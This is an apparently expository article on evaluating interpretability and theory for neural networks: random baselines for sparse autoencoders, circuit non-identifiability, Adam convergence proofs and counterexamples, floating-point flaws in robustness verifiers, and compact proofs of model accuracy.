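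A null baseline can also support a claim. Probes on the small model Pythia-160m predict where a named place is on a map. The word embeddings alone explain about 45% of the variance in location. In a network with the same embeddings but the rest randomised, the figure fell to about 38% by the last layer, whereas in the trained network it rose slightly. The trained layers therefore add some information about geography, though much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

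Randomising all the weights tests whether training contributed anything, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomising the rest tests whether the later layers did. Researchers can also use shuffled labels or a partly trained network as a baseline. A paper that reports "better than random" needs to specify which baseline it used.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied this check to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several random versions of each. Some versions had entirely new weights, and one kept the trained embeddings. As a stricter control, they also fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, even when a word was repeated.

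For 100 features from each autoencoder, one language model wrote a description of the texts that activated the feature. A language model then used the description to judge which highlighted tokens had activated the feature. Researchers usually call a feature interpretable if the model does this well. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to guessing. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smallest model, where the random versions scored lower.

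A random network can produce describable features because text is already sparse, in the sense that only a few of the things it could be about are present at any point. If the input is $x = Dz$ with few nonzero entries in $z$, then a layer with random weights $W$ produces

$$Wx = (WD)z,$$

which is a combination of equally few features in new directions. Real layers aren't purely linear, but in simulations with small random networks, Heap and colleagues found that they preserved this structure or even increased it.

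The most common response is that the fault lies in the score, not the autoencoders. A feature that responds only to the word "river" is easy to describe, and random networks have plenty of such features. Heap and colleagues' own data support this. They measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained networks, the spread increased in later layers, as it should if those layers hold more abstract features. In random networks, most features at every layer responded to only one token or a few. An earlier Anthropic study also found that description scores did distinguish a trained one-layer transformer from a random one.

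Heap and colleagues accept much of this. Their paper first appeared under the title *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and the new title is about the metrics. They say they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing extra in trained models. Their narrower conclusion still matters because many papers have cited a high average description score as evidence that an autoencoder found what the network learned.

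Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. They worked mainly with Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. One version had fixed random feature directions, another had random rules for when each feature responds, and a third, "soft-frozen" version could adjust its directions as long as they kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. These partly random autoencoders had nearly the same main scores as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for description, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding single concepts, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts.

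The soft-frozen version is much less random than it sounds, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a real feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The stricter versions did worse on some measures. In one comparison, the fully trained autoencoder explained 85% of the variance, the soft-frozen version 79%, and the two strict versions 58% and 60%. Both strict versions also scored about 0.6 on editing facts.

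In the test for single concepts, however, frozen random directions matched full training, and both scored 0.70 at one setting. With 73,728 features to choose from, one will often correlate with a given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate autoencoders, not as a rejection of the method, which seems right. An autoencoder that clearly beat all three versions would provide better evidence than current scores do.

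### Why discovered circuits vary

If several explanations fit equally well, the one a researcher reports will depend on details that shouldn't matter. The clearest case is Mahale's study of GPT-2 small, in which the claim about the circuit depended heavily on the analyst's settings. In neuroscience, too, research groups that analysed the same brain data to answer the same question reached different results.

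The number of circuits also varies between training runs. The two XOR networks that Méloux and colleagues describe in detail have the same design, but one has 85 perfect circuits and the other has 59. When they added noise to the training inputs, the average number of circuits fell from 52 to 29, and the number of labellings per circuit rose from about 2,300 to 16,400. Networks trained on unbalanced inputs had more circuits than those trained on balanced ones. The size of that effect is unclear, because the paper's linear fit predicts −96 circuits for perfectly balanced inputs.

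More data will reduce some of this variation but not all of it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two neurons $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either neuron is 1. The network therefore always outputs $X$. Suppose that ablating a neuron sets it to 0, and that a circuit's prediction is the network's output when every neuron outside the circuit is ablated.

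| Circuit | Ordinary runs | $A$ set to 1 when $X = 0$ | $B$ set to 1 when $X = 0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ alone | Correct | Correct | Predicts 0, but the network outputs 1 |
| $B$ alone | Correct | Predicts 0, but the network outputs 1 | Correct |
| $A$ and $B$ | Correct | Correct | Correct |

Someone who tests only ordinary runs and prefers small circuits will report either $A$ or $B$. A search program's choice between them might depend on rounding errors or the order in which it lists the neurons. More ordinary runs wouldn't help, since both circuits are right every time, but two interventions are enough to decide between them.

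### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, much as a statistician treats an average from a sample. They would have to state three things: the questions $q$ that the explanation should answer and how much weight each gets ($\mu$), the kinds of explanation they considered ($\mathcal{E}$), and how they measure a wrong answer ($D$). The error of an explanation $e$ is then

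$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\big[D(\text{network's answer},\ e\text{'s answer})\big].$$

The explanation is identifiable if exactly one member of $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest error. In the example with two copies, $A$ alone, $B$ alone and the pair all have zero error on ordinary runs, but only the pair has zero error once the questions include both interventions. When some explanation has zero error on every question, adding questions can remove members from the set of explanations with zero error but cannot add any.

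The proposal asks researchers to report:

- the lowest error they found, since even the best explanation may be poor;
- every explanation that fits about equally well, if there are several;
- how much the result changes with other samples, random seeds and settings;
- how the result compares with a named alternative, such as a random network or a rival algorithm.

Most of these checks take little computing time, since researchers can resample activations they have already saved, shuffle labels or rotate activations. Listing the explanations that fit equally well is the hardest, because nobody can enumerate the circuits in a large model. Researchers could realistically run the search several times with different settings, report every circuit that passes, and state that there may be more.

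The framework doesn't stop researchers from choosing the set of candidate explanations $\mathcal{E}$ so that their favourite wins. Finding that one algorithm fits better than another shows nothing about a third. The proposal requires researchers to disclose their choice of $\mathcal{E}$, so readers can at least see that it was an assumption. The proposal also exempts exploratory work.

A random network is usually the easiest alternative to beat. Comparing against it tests whether training mattered, but a result can beat it by a wide margin and still be consistent with several mechanisms. For the circuits that complete sentences with names, a more demanding alternative would be an equally large set of attention heads, chosen by the same search with the original heads excluded.

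### Can several explanations be right?

Many philosophers of science think that complex systems need more than one explanation. For example, an account of which heads in GPT-2 small copy names and an account of which algorithm the network follows can both be true. If these philosophers are right, it seems misguided to require a unique explanation.

Méloux and colleagues anticipated this objection. They count two explanations as incompatible only if they address the same behaviour, simplify it in the same way, and still disagree about the algorithm or its location. Explanations at different levels therefore don't count against identifiability. The objection does apply to some of their totals, which include both "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", even though these are logically equivalent.

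Physics has harder cases, such as the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Physicists use whichever is more convenient. The two compass autoencoders may be a similar case if no intervention distinguishes them. A researcher could then use either one, as long as they didn't claim that "north" is one of the network's basic features and "northeast" is not. Researchers have also published rival accounts of how small networks learn group operations, such as combining rotations, and compact proofs are one way to compare them.

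Even for a pragmatist who only wants an explanation to be useful for prediction and control, whether uniqueness matters depends on the use. In the network with two copies, the circuit "$A$ alone" predicts every ordinary output perfectly. But if the output were harmful and a developer relied on this explanation and removed $A$ to prevent it, the network would still produce it.

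## What a theorem about a network has to state

If a theorem covers every input to a network, it holds whichever of several rival explanations a researcher prefers. That makes proof attractive, but a correct theorem can still be about something other than the network in question. Readers should be able to find five things in the statement and its proof:

- the exact object, meaning which network or class of networks and, if it matters, how the computer runs it;
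- the order of "for every" and "there is", which logicians call quantifiers;
- the assumptions, which the real network has to meet;
- the constants, which have to leave a bound that tells people more than they knew already;
- a complete proof, in which someone else can check each step.

### Universal approximation

Suppose a paper claims, "By the universal approximation theorem, our model can learn to diagnose pneumonia." According to the best-known version of that theorem, for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded region $K$, and every tolerance $\delta > 0$, there is a network $N$ with one hidden layer such that

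$$|f(x) - N(x)| < \delta \quad \text{for every } x \in K.$$

In this statement, the network is chosen after $f$ and $\delta$, so it can be as large as they require. "Our model" has a fixed size and, once trained, fixed weights, so the theorem is about other networks. The theorem also holds when $f$ is the function that gives the wrong diagnosis every time, so it is no evidence that a model will learn the right one. *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) cites proofs that common training methods can, with high probability, miss the best weights even in networks with one hidden layer.

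How to correct the statement depends on what the writer wants to claim. "Some network with one hidden layer matches this diagnostic rule to within 0.01" follows from the universal approximation theorem if the rule is continuous. "Our model diagnoses 91% of new X-rays correctly" needs evidence from a test set. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky's theorem about one-layer transformers is more informative than the universal approximation theorem because it relates the size of the network to the length of the input.

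### The 2014 theorem about Adam

Lipton and Steinhardt used the convergence proof for Adam as an example of a spurious theorem. Researchers have since proved results on both sides, which makes Adam a good test of all five criteria. For each weight $x$, the method keeps a running average $m$ of the gradient $g$ and another, $v$, of the squared gradient:

$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

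Here $\alpha_t$ is the step size, and $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ set how slowly old values decay in the averages. With $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $v$ reflects roughly the last thousand steps. Dividing by $\sqrt{v}$ makes step sizes similar for weights with large and small gradients.

Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, analysed a setting where the method chooses its weights at each step and only then learns the loss $f_t$. They measured its regret, the total loss minus that of the best fixed choice:

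$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

Kingma and Ba's convergence theorem for Adam assumes that the losses are convex, the gradients are bounded, and the weight vectors at any two steps stay within a fixed distance of each other. The step size has to shrink as $1/\sqrt{t}$, $\beta_1$ has to decay during training, and $\beta_1^2/\sqrt{\beta_2}$ has to be below 1. Under these conditions, regret grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average regret $R(T)/T$ goes to zero. They acknowledged that the analysis does not cover neural networks.

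The constants are a problem even on convex losses. For each weight, the bound includes the term

$$\frac{D^2 G \sqrt{1-\beta_2}}{2\alpha(1-\beta_1)(1-\lambda)^2},$$

where $D$ limits the distance between weight settings, $G$ limits the gradient, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which $\beta_1$ decays. The paper gives $1 - 10^{-8}$ as a typical $\lambda$. With its default settings of $\alpha = 0.001$, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, the term is about $1.6 \times 10^{18} D^2 G$. Convexity alone limits the regret to $DG$ per weight per step. If $D = 1$, the theorem therefore adds nothing until training has run for more than $10^{18}$ steps.

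The proof was also wrong, but other researchers relied on it. *Neural Taylor Approximations* (2016) quoted the result as a theorem under the heading "Adam has no-regret". *Adam Accumulation to Reduce Memory Footprints of both Activations and Gradients* (2023) reused both the theorem and its method of proof several years after a counterexample appeared.

### A counterexample with three losses

That counterexample comes from Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*. A single weight $x$ has to stay between −1 and 1, and the losses repeat every three steps: $Cx$, $-x$, $-x$, with $C > 2$. They add up to $(C-2)x$, so the best fixed choice is $x = -1$. The researchers set $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2)$, which is 0.1 if $C = 3$. Once $v$ has settled into a repeating pattern, Adam makes these moves:

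| Loss | Gradient | $v$ | Move, in step sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 3 | 8.21 | 1.05 left |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.72 | 0.76 right |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.07 | 0.97 right |

The first gradient is three times as large as the others, but it increases the average that Adam divides by, so the move to the left is only slightly longer than each move to the right. Over three steps, $x$ moves 0.68 step sizes to the right, and Adam ends up at $x = 1$, the worst point available. Gradient descent without the division would move $x$ one step size to the left over the same three steps.

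The full proof is by induction, starting at $x = 1$. In each round of three steps, the first step moves $x$ left by less than 1, the next two together move it at least as far right, and the limit on $x$ stops it at 1 again. With $C = 3$, the losses in each round total at least $3 - 1 - 1 = 1$, compared with $-3 + 1 + 1 = -1$ at the best fixed choice of $x$. The average regret is therefore at least 2/3 per step, however long training lasts. The example meets the assumptions of the 2014 theorem, so the theorem is false.

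The original proof wrongly assumed that $\sqrt{v_t}/\alpha_t$ never decreases, which means that Adam's effective step size never grows. In the table, $v$ falls from 8.21 to 1.07 in two steps. Reddi and colleagues proposed a variant, AMSGrad, that makes the assumption true by dividing by the square root of the largest $v$ so far. Heilman and Mohanty remark that people still seem to use Adam more.

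### When Adam does converge

Nobody trains a language model with $\beta_2 = 0.1$. On the same three losses with $\beta_2 = 0.999$, $x$ moves about half a step size to the left in each round, towards the correct answer. Reddi and colleagues also proved a broader result: for every $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, there is a convex problem on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero. GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 all used $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.95$, which meet this condition. But in this theorem the problem is chosen after the settings, so the researchers could design it to make Adam fail with those settings. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that Adam fails when training GPT-3.

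*Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reverses the order by fixing the class of problems before choosing Adam's settings. It proves that for every class that meets its assumptions, Adam converges with some settings. The losses don't have to be convex, but the conclusion is weaker than the one from 2014. Adam approaches a point where the gradient is zero, or a region around such points, and the points may not be minima.

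Very simple networks violate one of the assumptions that Zhang and colleagues call mild. It requires a finite number $L$ such that the gradients at any two weight settings differ by at most $L$ times the distance between those settings. A network with two weights and output $w_1 w_2 x$, trained to output 1 when $x = 1$, has loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$. The second derivative with respect to $w_1$ is $2w_2^2$, which has no upper limit, so no finite $L$ works for all weights. A finite $L$ may exist in the region that training visits, but then someone has to show that training stays there.

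The theorem also requires $\beta_2$ to be at least

$$1 - c\,\frac{1-\beta_1^n}{n^5},$$

where $n$ is the number of batches that make up the dataset and $c$ is a constant that the statement leaves open. If $c = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the default $\beta_2$ of 0.999 is high enough only for datasets of up to three batches. With 1,000 batches, $\beta_2$ would have to be within $10^{-15}$ of 1, and a 32-bit number can't get that close without being 1. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the fifth power is the best possible, so the true threshold may be much lower.

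Heilman and Mohanty strengthened the negative result. For every $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, they give a three-step sequence with slopes between 1 and 3 on which average regret does not go to zero, so the failure can occur without rare, enormous gradients. But their formulas imply that with Adam's default settings, the first slope has to be below about 2.00005, and the average regret is then less than 0.00004 per step, which a practitioner could reasonably ignore.

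Heilman and Mohanty also found gaps, which they consider fixable, in Zhang and colleagues' proof that Adam can diverge when $\beta_2$ is low. The proof uses a loss defined by one formula to the left of $x = -1$ and another to the right. At that point the formulas give $(3-a)/2$ and $a$, which agree only if $a = 1$, but Zhang and colleagues suggest a different value for $a$.

| What is wrong | Flawed sentence | Repair |
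|---|---|---|
| Order of quantifiers | "Adam diverges with the settings used for GPT-3." | "For the settings used for GPT-3, there is a sequence of convex losses on which Adam's average regret does not go to zero." |
| Assumptions | "Adam provably converges, so our training run will." | "Adam provably converges if the gradient has a finite $L$. Our network's does not, so we report the loss curve instead." |
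| Constants | "A large enough $\beta_2$ guarantees convergence." | "With our 1,000 batches, the guarantee needs a $\beta_2$ far above the 0.999 we used." |
| Proof | "Adam's inventors proved that its average regret goes to zero." | "On bounded convex problems, AMSGrad's average regret goes to zero if $\beta_1$ decays." |

### Real numbers and computer arithmetic

A theorem can also describe a different network from the one that runs, in a way that is harder to notice. Most theorems treat weights and activations as real numbers, but computers use floating-point arithmetic, which stores a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, give the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 1 in 64-bit arithmetic but 0 in 32-bit arithmetic, because 32-bit arithmetic rounds $2^{24} + 1$ to $2^{24}$. Subtracting before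 adding 1 gives 1 in both. Parallel hardware can add the same numbers in a different order each time, so one network can give different outputs for the same input.

Universal approximation needs a new proof for networks that use floating-point arithmetic. A network can find the smaller of $x$ and $y$ by computing $x - \max(x - y, 0)$, but if $x$ is 1 and $y$ is tiny, $x - y$ rounds to 1 and the network outputs 0 instead of $y$. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves that, despite such errors, floating-point networks with suitable activation functions can exactly represent every function from floating-point inputs between −1 and 1 to floating-point outputs. This is possible because there are only finitely many such inputs.

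Rounding matters most for verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a property of a network. A typical property is robustness: the network gives the same label to every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a given one. Jia and Rinard showed that ignoring rounding can make these proofs wrong (*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, 2020). They found images for which a verifier had certified robustness, although the running network gave a different label to another image within distance $\varepsilon$. Szász and colleagues proved that bounds that are correct for a network in real-number arithmetic may not hold when it is deployed. They also built networks whose behaviour depends on the hardware and software that runs them, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on these networks.

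Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides the clearest case, because the program under test was itself formally verified. It certifies an input when

$$m > L\varepsilon,$$

where $m$ is the lead of the winning label's score over another label's, and $L$ limits how fast that lead can change as the input changes. The program does its own sums in exact fractions, so its only weakness was the assumption that the network does too. Murray found false certificates for three normally trained image classifiers, but only at distances of roughly $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$. A search at the usual distances found none.

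Murray then altered the weights of one classifier to magnify its rounding errors. The altered classifier still labelled 98.33% of a standard test set of handwritten digits correctly, down from 98.40%. The program certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images at a distance of 0.3, and a search showed that at least 24 of these certificates were false. The two networks are nearly identical in real arithmetic, so the program could not distinguish them.

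This can be fixed by bounding how far rounding can shift the lead and requiring $m > L\varepsilon + E$, where $E$ is that bound. The theorem then applies to the network in 32-bit arithmetic. On the handwritten digits, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly labelled fell only from 95.40% to 95.17%. On a set of small colour photographs, it fell from 35.95% to 16.96%, though measuring some of the rounding errors raised it to 27.52%. With 16-bit arithmetic, which is common in large language models, the method certified nothing.

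### What a proof checker settles

Lean and Rocq are proof checkers. A user writes the definitions, the theorem and the proof in a formal language, and a small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows. A checker would have rejected the 2014 proof about Adam at the claim that the effective step size never grows. Developers have also built tools that use a language model to try to prove published theorems in Lean, which can expose missing conditions.

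Murray checked the theory behind the new certificates in Rocq, building on an existing library about rounding errors in linear algebra and taking only standard facts about matrix norms as axioms. Claude Code and ChatGPT helped develop the formal proofs, while Murray audited the definitions, the axioms and the statements of the main theorems. This division of labour is sensible because Rocq will catch a false step in a proof, but it can't check whether the "network" in the formal statement matches the network running on a computer.

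A checker will also accept a theorem whose assumptions contradict each other, because anything follows from a contradiction. For example, someone could define the loss $(w_1 w_2 - 1)^2$, falsely assume that its gradient has a finite Lipschitz constant $L$, and prove that training always succeeds. A useful safeguard is to prove formally that at least one network meets the assumptions, preferably the network the paper is about.

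In Murray's work, a separate Python program that no checker has verified issues the certificates. Murray compared its real-number calculations with the outputs of the older, verified program, and they matched. The theorem also assumes a standard rounding rule, but some systems replace extremely small results with zero. A pen-and-paper extension covers those systems, but specialised chips and combined operations remain future work.

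### Theorems whose assumptions fail

Strict criteria would exclude a lot of useful theory. Simon and colleagues argue that a science of deep learning should prioritize accurate predictions of average behaviour over rigorous worst-case bounds. They point out that physicists derive the ideal gas law for infinitely many particles and then apply it to real gases.

The theory of step sizes is probably the best example of a theory that partly describes neural networks even though they violate its assumptions. On the quadratic loss $\tfrac{1}{2}ax^2$, each step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ replaces $x$ with $(1 - \eta a)x$, so $|x|$ grows without limit if the curvature $a$ is above $2/\eta$. A neural network's loss isn't quadratic, but when researchers train typical networks on the whole dataset at every step, the largest curvature rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays near it. The quadratic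 theory gives the right threshold but wrongly predicts that training will diverge beyond it. Later work explained the difference by including the cubic term in the expansion of the loss.

In the first theory of infinitely wide networks, a network's internal features barely change during training. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the theory unrealistic and often too pessimistic about how much data a network needs. Researchers then found that shrinking the final layer's weights more strongly than the first theory did lets the features change even at infinite width. This led to rules for choosing training settings on a small model and reusing them on a large one. Many theorists believe that real networks are noisy, finite versions of infinite ones, but nobody has yet stated this precisely or proved it.

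Even the Adam theorem with the implausible threshold is useful in practice, because it suggests raising $\beta_2$ when batches are small. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, the best $\beta_2$ for a model with 1.2 billion parameters was 0.999 with a batch size of 64 and 0.95 with a batch size of 2,048 or more.

These are good reasons to keep proving theorems about idealised networks, but in each case the evidence about real networks came from measurement. A paper should therefore state the theorem with its assumptions and report the measurement as a separate claim. Guarantees against deliberate attack are different because the attacker chooses the input or even the weights. Accurate predictions of average behaviour would not have exposed the 24 false certificates.

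## Turning an explanation into a proof

Murray's certificates are theorems about particular trained networks, but the program that issues them doesn't use any explanation of how those networks work. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposed using such an explanation in the proof. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands the network should be able to prove almost the same accuracy with much less work. Such a proof is called compact, and the explanation behind it can be judged by how much work the proof saves and how close the proven figure is to the true accuracy.

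### What a verifier has to guarantee

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, describe such a proof in terms of a verifier. This is a program $V$ that takes in a network's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$, written in a form the program can read, and returns a number. If $\alpha(\theta)$ is the network's true accuracy over all inputs, three properties matter:

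- Soundness: $V(\theta, \pi) \le \alpha(\theta)$ for every network and every explanation, including false explanations.
- Tightness: how close $V(\theta, \pi)$ comes to $\alpha(\theta)$.
- Length: the number of arithmetic operations $V$ performs. A record of the run, together with a general argument that $V$ is sound, is the proof.

A program can be sound without using an explanation. If it always returns 0, it is very fast, but its bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information. If it runs the network on every input, its bound is perfectly tight, but it is slow. A good explanation should allow a verifier that is both fast and fairly tight.

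A sound verifier has to assume that whatever the explanation leaves out does as much damage as it could. Suppose the explained parts of a network put the right answer 10 logits ahead on some input. If a quick calculation shows that the unexplained parts can change that lead by at most 4, the verifier can count the input as correct. If the limit is 12, the verifier has to count the input as wrong, even if the real change is only 1, because otherwise it would overstate the accuracy of some other network with the same limit. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation, because it replaces the unexplained parts with the most harmful output they could produce instead of with zero or an average.

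### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues tried this on a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. They trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds, and the average accuracy was 0.9992. The task has about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to check them all, so they could compare every bound with the true value.

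The head attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to. On average, raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4, and the last number in the sequence has little effect on this factor. In the sequence 50, 49, 49, 49, the three 49s together therefore get about 0.87 times the weight of the 50, so the 50 gets 53% of the attention. The head copies reliably except for numbers below about 7. This should matter only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one sequence in 7,000.

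Gross and colleagues wrote 102 verifiers. One uses brute force, one is "cubic" (its computation grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens), and the other 100 are faster still.

| Proof | What the verifier goes through | Operations | Average bound on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | Every sequence | $2^{47}$, about 140 trillion | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | Combinations of three numbers | $2^{25}$, about 34 million | 0.9531 |
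| Sub-cubic | Combinations of two numbers | $2^{21}$, about 2 million | 0.702 |

The cubic proof relies on the fact that a head's output is a weighted average. For example, the network is right on the sequence 20, 50, 30, 10 if it is right on the simpler sequences with the same largest and last numbers, such as 20, 50, 20, 10 and 30, 50, 30, 10. The verifier therefore needs to check only sequences with at most three different numbers. It also assumes the worst-case order of the numbers, which weakens the bound only slightly because position hardly affects these networks.

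To stay sub-cubic, a proof can't check every combination of three numbers, so it needs the rest of the explanation. If the third number is well below the largest, the head attends to it only weakly, and the verifier can assume the worst about what the head copies from it without weakening the bound much. The bound also depends on how the verifier combines worst cases. Suppose one part of the network changes the lead by +5 when the largest number is even and −5 when it is odd, and another part does the reverse, give or take 0.1. Taking the worst case of each part separately gives −10.1, although their combined effect is never below −0.1. Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss by moving the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before looking for the worst case. Without this step, the sub-cubic bound falls from 0.702 to 0.349.

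These results are reasonable evidence that understanding a network shortens proofs about it. For each proof, Gross and colleagues counted how many numbers someone would still have to measure to describe the network fully, assuming the structure the proof relies on is correct. The count was about $2^{30}$ for brute force, $2^{14}$ for the cubic proof and $2^{13}$ for the sub-cubic one. Bounds were also tighter for networks that fitted the explanation better, but the fit accounted for only 41% of the variation even for the type of proof with the clearest trend. The 100 sub-cubic verifiers are combinations of three design choices, so they aren't 100 independent tests.

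The table also shows that a tight bound needn't reveal the mechanism. The cubic proof guarantees 95% accuracy with about four million times less computation than brute force, but its weighted-average argument holds for any one-layer transformer without MLPs, so someone could have written it without knowing that the head attends more to larger numbers. Only the sub-cubic proofs depend on that part of the explanation, and their best average bound is 25 percentage points lower.

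### The dispute over group multiplication

Compact proofs are more useful when researchers disagree about a mechanism, as they did about networks trained to multiply elements of a group. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the ways of rearranging a row of cards. Starting from 1 2 3 4, swapping the first and third cards gives 3 2 1 4, and reversing the row then gives 4 1 2 3. Reversing first and then swapping gives 2 3 4 1, so the order matters. Five cards have 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 ordered pairs. The networks have one hidden layer. They take in a pair of rearrangements and output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing one after the other.

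Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the networks turn each rearrangement into a matrix. A representation $\rho$ assigns a matrix to each element of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. For the hours on a clock, the matrix for $k$ hours is a rotation by $30k$ degrees. Chughtai and colleagues' algorithm multiplies $\rho(a)$ by $\rho(b)$ and gives each candidate answer $c$ a logit equal to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of $\rho(abc^{-1})$. For a clock, this is

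$$2\cos\big(30^\circ \times (a + b - c)\big).$$

If $a$ is 5 and $b$ is 9, the correct answer, 2 o'clock, scores 2, while 3 o'clock scores 1.73 and 8 o'clock scores −2. The correct answer always scores highest.

For five cards, Chughtai and colleagues found that traces from two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in one network's logits. When they replaced the logits with this approximation, the loss on test data fell by 70%. They also reported finding the matrices in the network's weights and activations, and ablations supported their account.

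Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and disagreed. Apart from a simple representation that records whether a rearrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps, they found no evidence of matrix multiplication. They found neurons that sort rearrangements into cosets, which here are sets such as "all 24 rearrangements that move the card in place 5 to place 2". In their example, one neuron tests whether the combined rearrangement moves the card in place 5 to place 1:

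1. The rearrangement applied first moves that card to some place $k$. It adds −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4 to the neuron's total, for $k$ from 1 to 5.
2. The other rearrangement moves a card from some place $m$ to place 1. It adds 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, for $m$ from 1 to 5.
3. The total is zero exactly when $k = m$, which is when the card ends up in place 1.

The neuron then replaces a negative total with zero (ReLU), so the network needs several neurons to make each test reliable. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any rearrangement of five cards. Stander and colleagues argue that the logits match the traces anyway, because a network that counts shared cosets produces a similar pattern.

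They also tested their coset account with interventions. For example, the neurons only need to distinguish zero from non-zero totals, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value should reduce the loss. Across 128 networks, the average loss fell from about $2 \times 10^{-6}$ to $4 \times 10^{-13}$. But Wu and colleagues later ran the same interventions on a network that the coset account could not fit and got results in the same direction. The results were therefore only weak evidence for the account, although different results could have shown that it was wrong.

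Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had missed. For four cards, one representation rotates and reflects a tetrahedron, so that each rearrangement of the cards moves the four corners in the same way. For five cards, the corresponding shape has five evenly spaced corners in four dimensions. Each neuron in a circuit belongs to a pair of corners $b$ and $b'$, and together the neurons give a candidate answer $z$ for the pair $x, y$ the logit

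$$f(z \mid x, y) = -\sum_{b,\,b'} b^\top \rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})\, b' \;\mathrm{ReLU}\big[a^\top (b - b')\big],$$

where $a$ is a fixed vector. When $z$ is correct, $\rho(x^{-1} z y^{-1})$ is the identity matrix and each term contains the product $b^\top b'$. This product is positive only when the two corners are the same, and then the ReLU factor is zero. For different corners it is negative, so the minus sign makes every remaining term count in favour of $z$. A wrong $z$ moves some corners onto others, which lets positive products through, and these count against it.

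Both earlier teams had identified real properties of individual neurons' input weights, but their accounts did not explain how the neurons fit together. Chughtai and colleagues had left the ReLU step unexplained, and the coset account did not determine which values the neurons should take. The new account also explains why networks learn one four-dimensional representation of the five-card group more often than another. The smallest suitable shape has five corners for the more common representation and ten for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

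The formula depends on $x$, $y$ and $z$ only through $x^{-1} z y^{-1}$, so a network that follows it exactly behaves the same way on all 14,400 pairs, and one check covers them all. Wu and colleagues' verifier uses this:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Work out by how much its correct logit beats every other logit.
3. For each pair, find a limit on how far the real network's logits can differ from the idealised ones.
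4. Count the pairs for which the lead is larger than the limit.

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on the five-card group. The verifier took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the networks. The bound was near 100% for about half of the networks and zero for the rest. When they examined the failures, they found that many of the networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the vector $a$ varied between neurons, and in others, some pairs of corners had no neuron. Among the 55 networks without either fault, the average bound was 91.7%. Because they identified these faults after seeing which bounds were poor, that average may make the explanation look better than it is.

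A verifier based on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network, and Wu and colleagues could get no informative bound from the earlier accounts alone. These results don't refute those accounts, because turning an explanation into a verifier takes judgement. Supporters of a rival explanation wrote the coset verifier, so a better verifier might exist. Wu and colleagues say that a tight bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a vacuous bound is not strong evidence against it. The bound of zero also doesn't reflect that the coset account was partly right.

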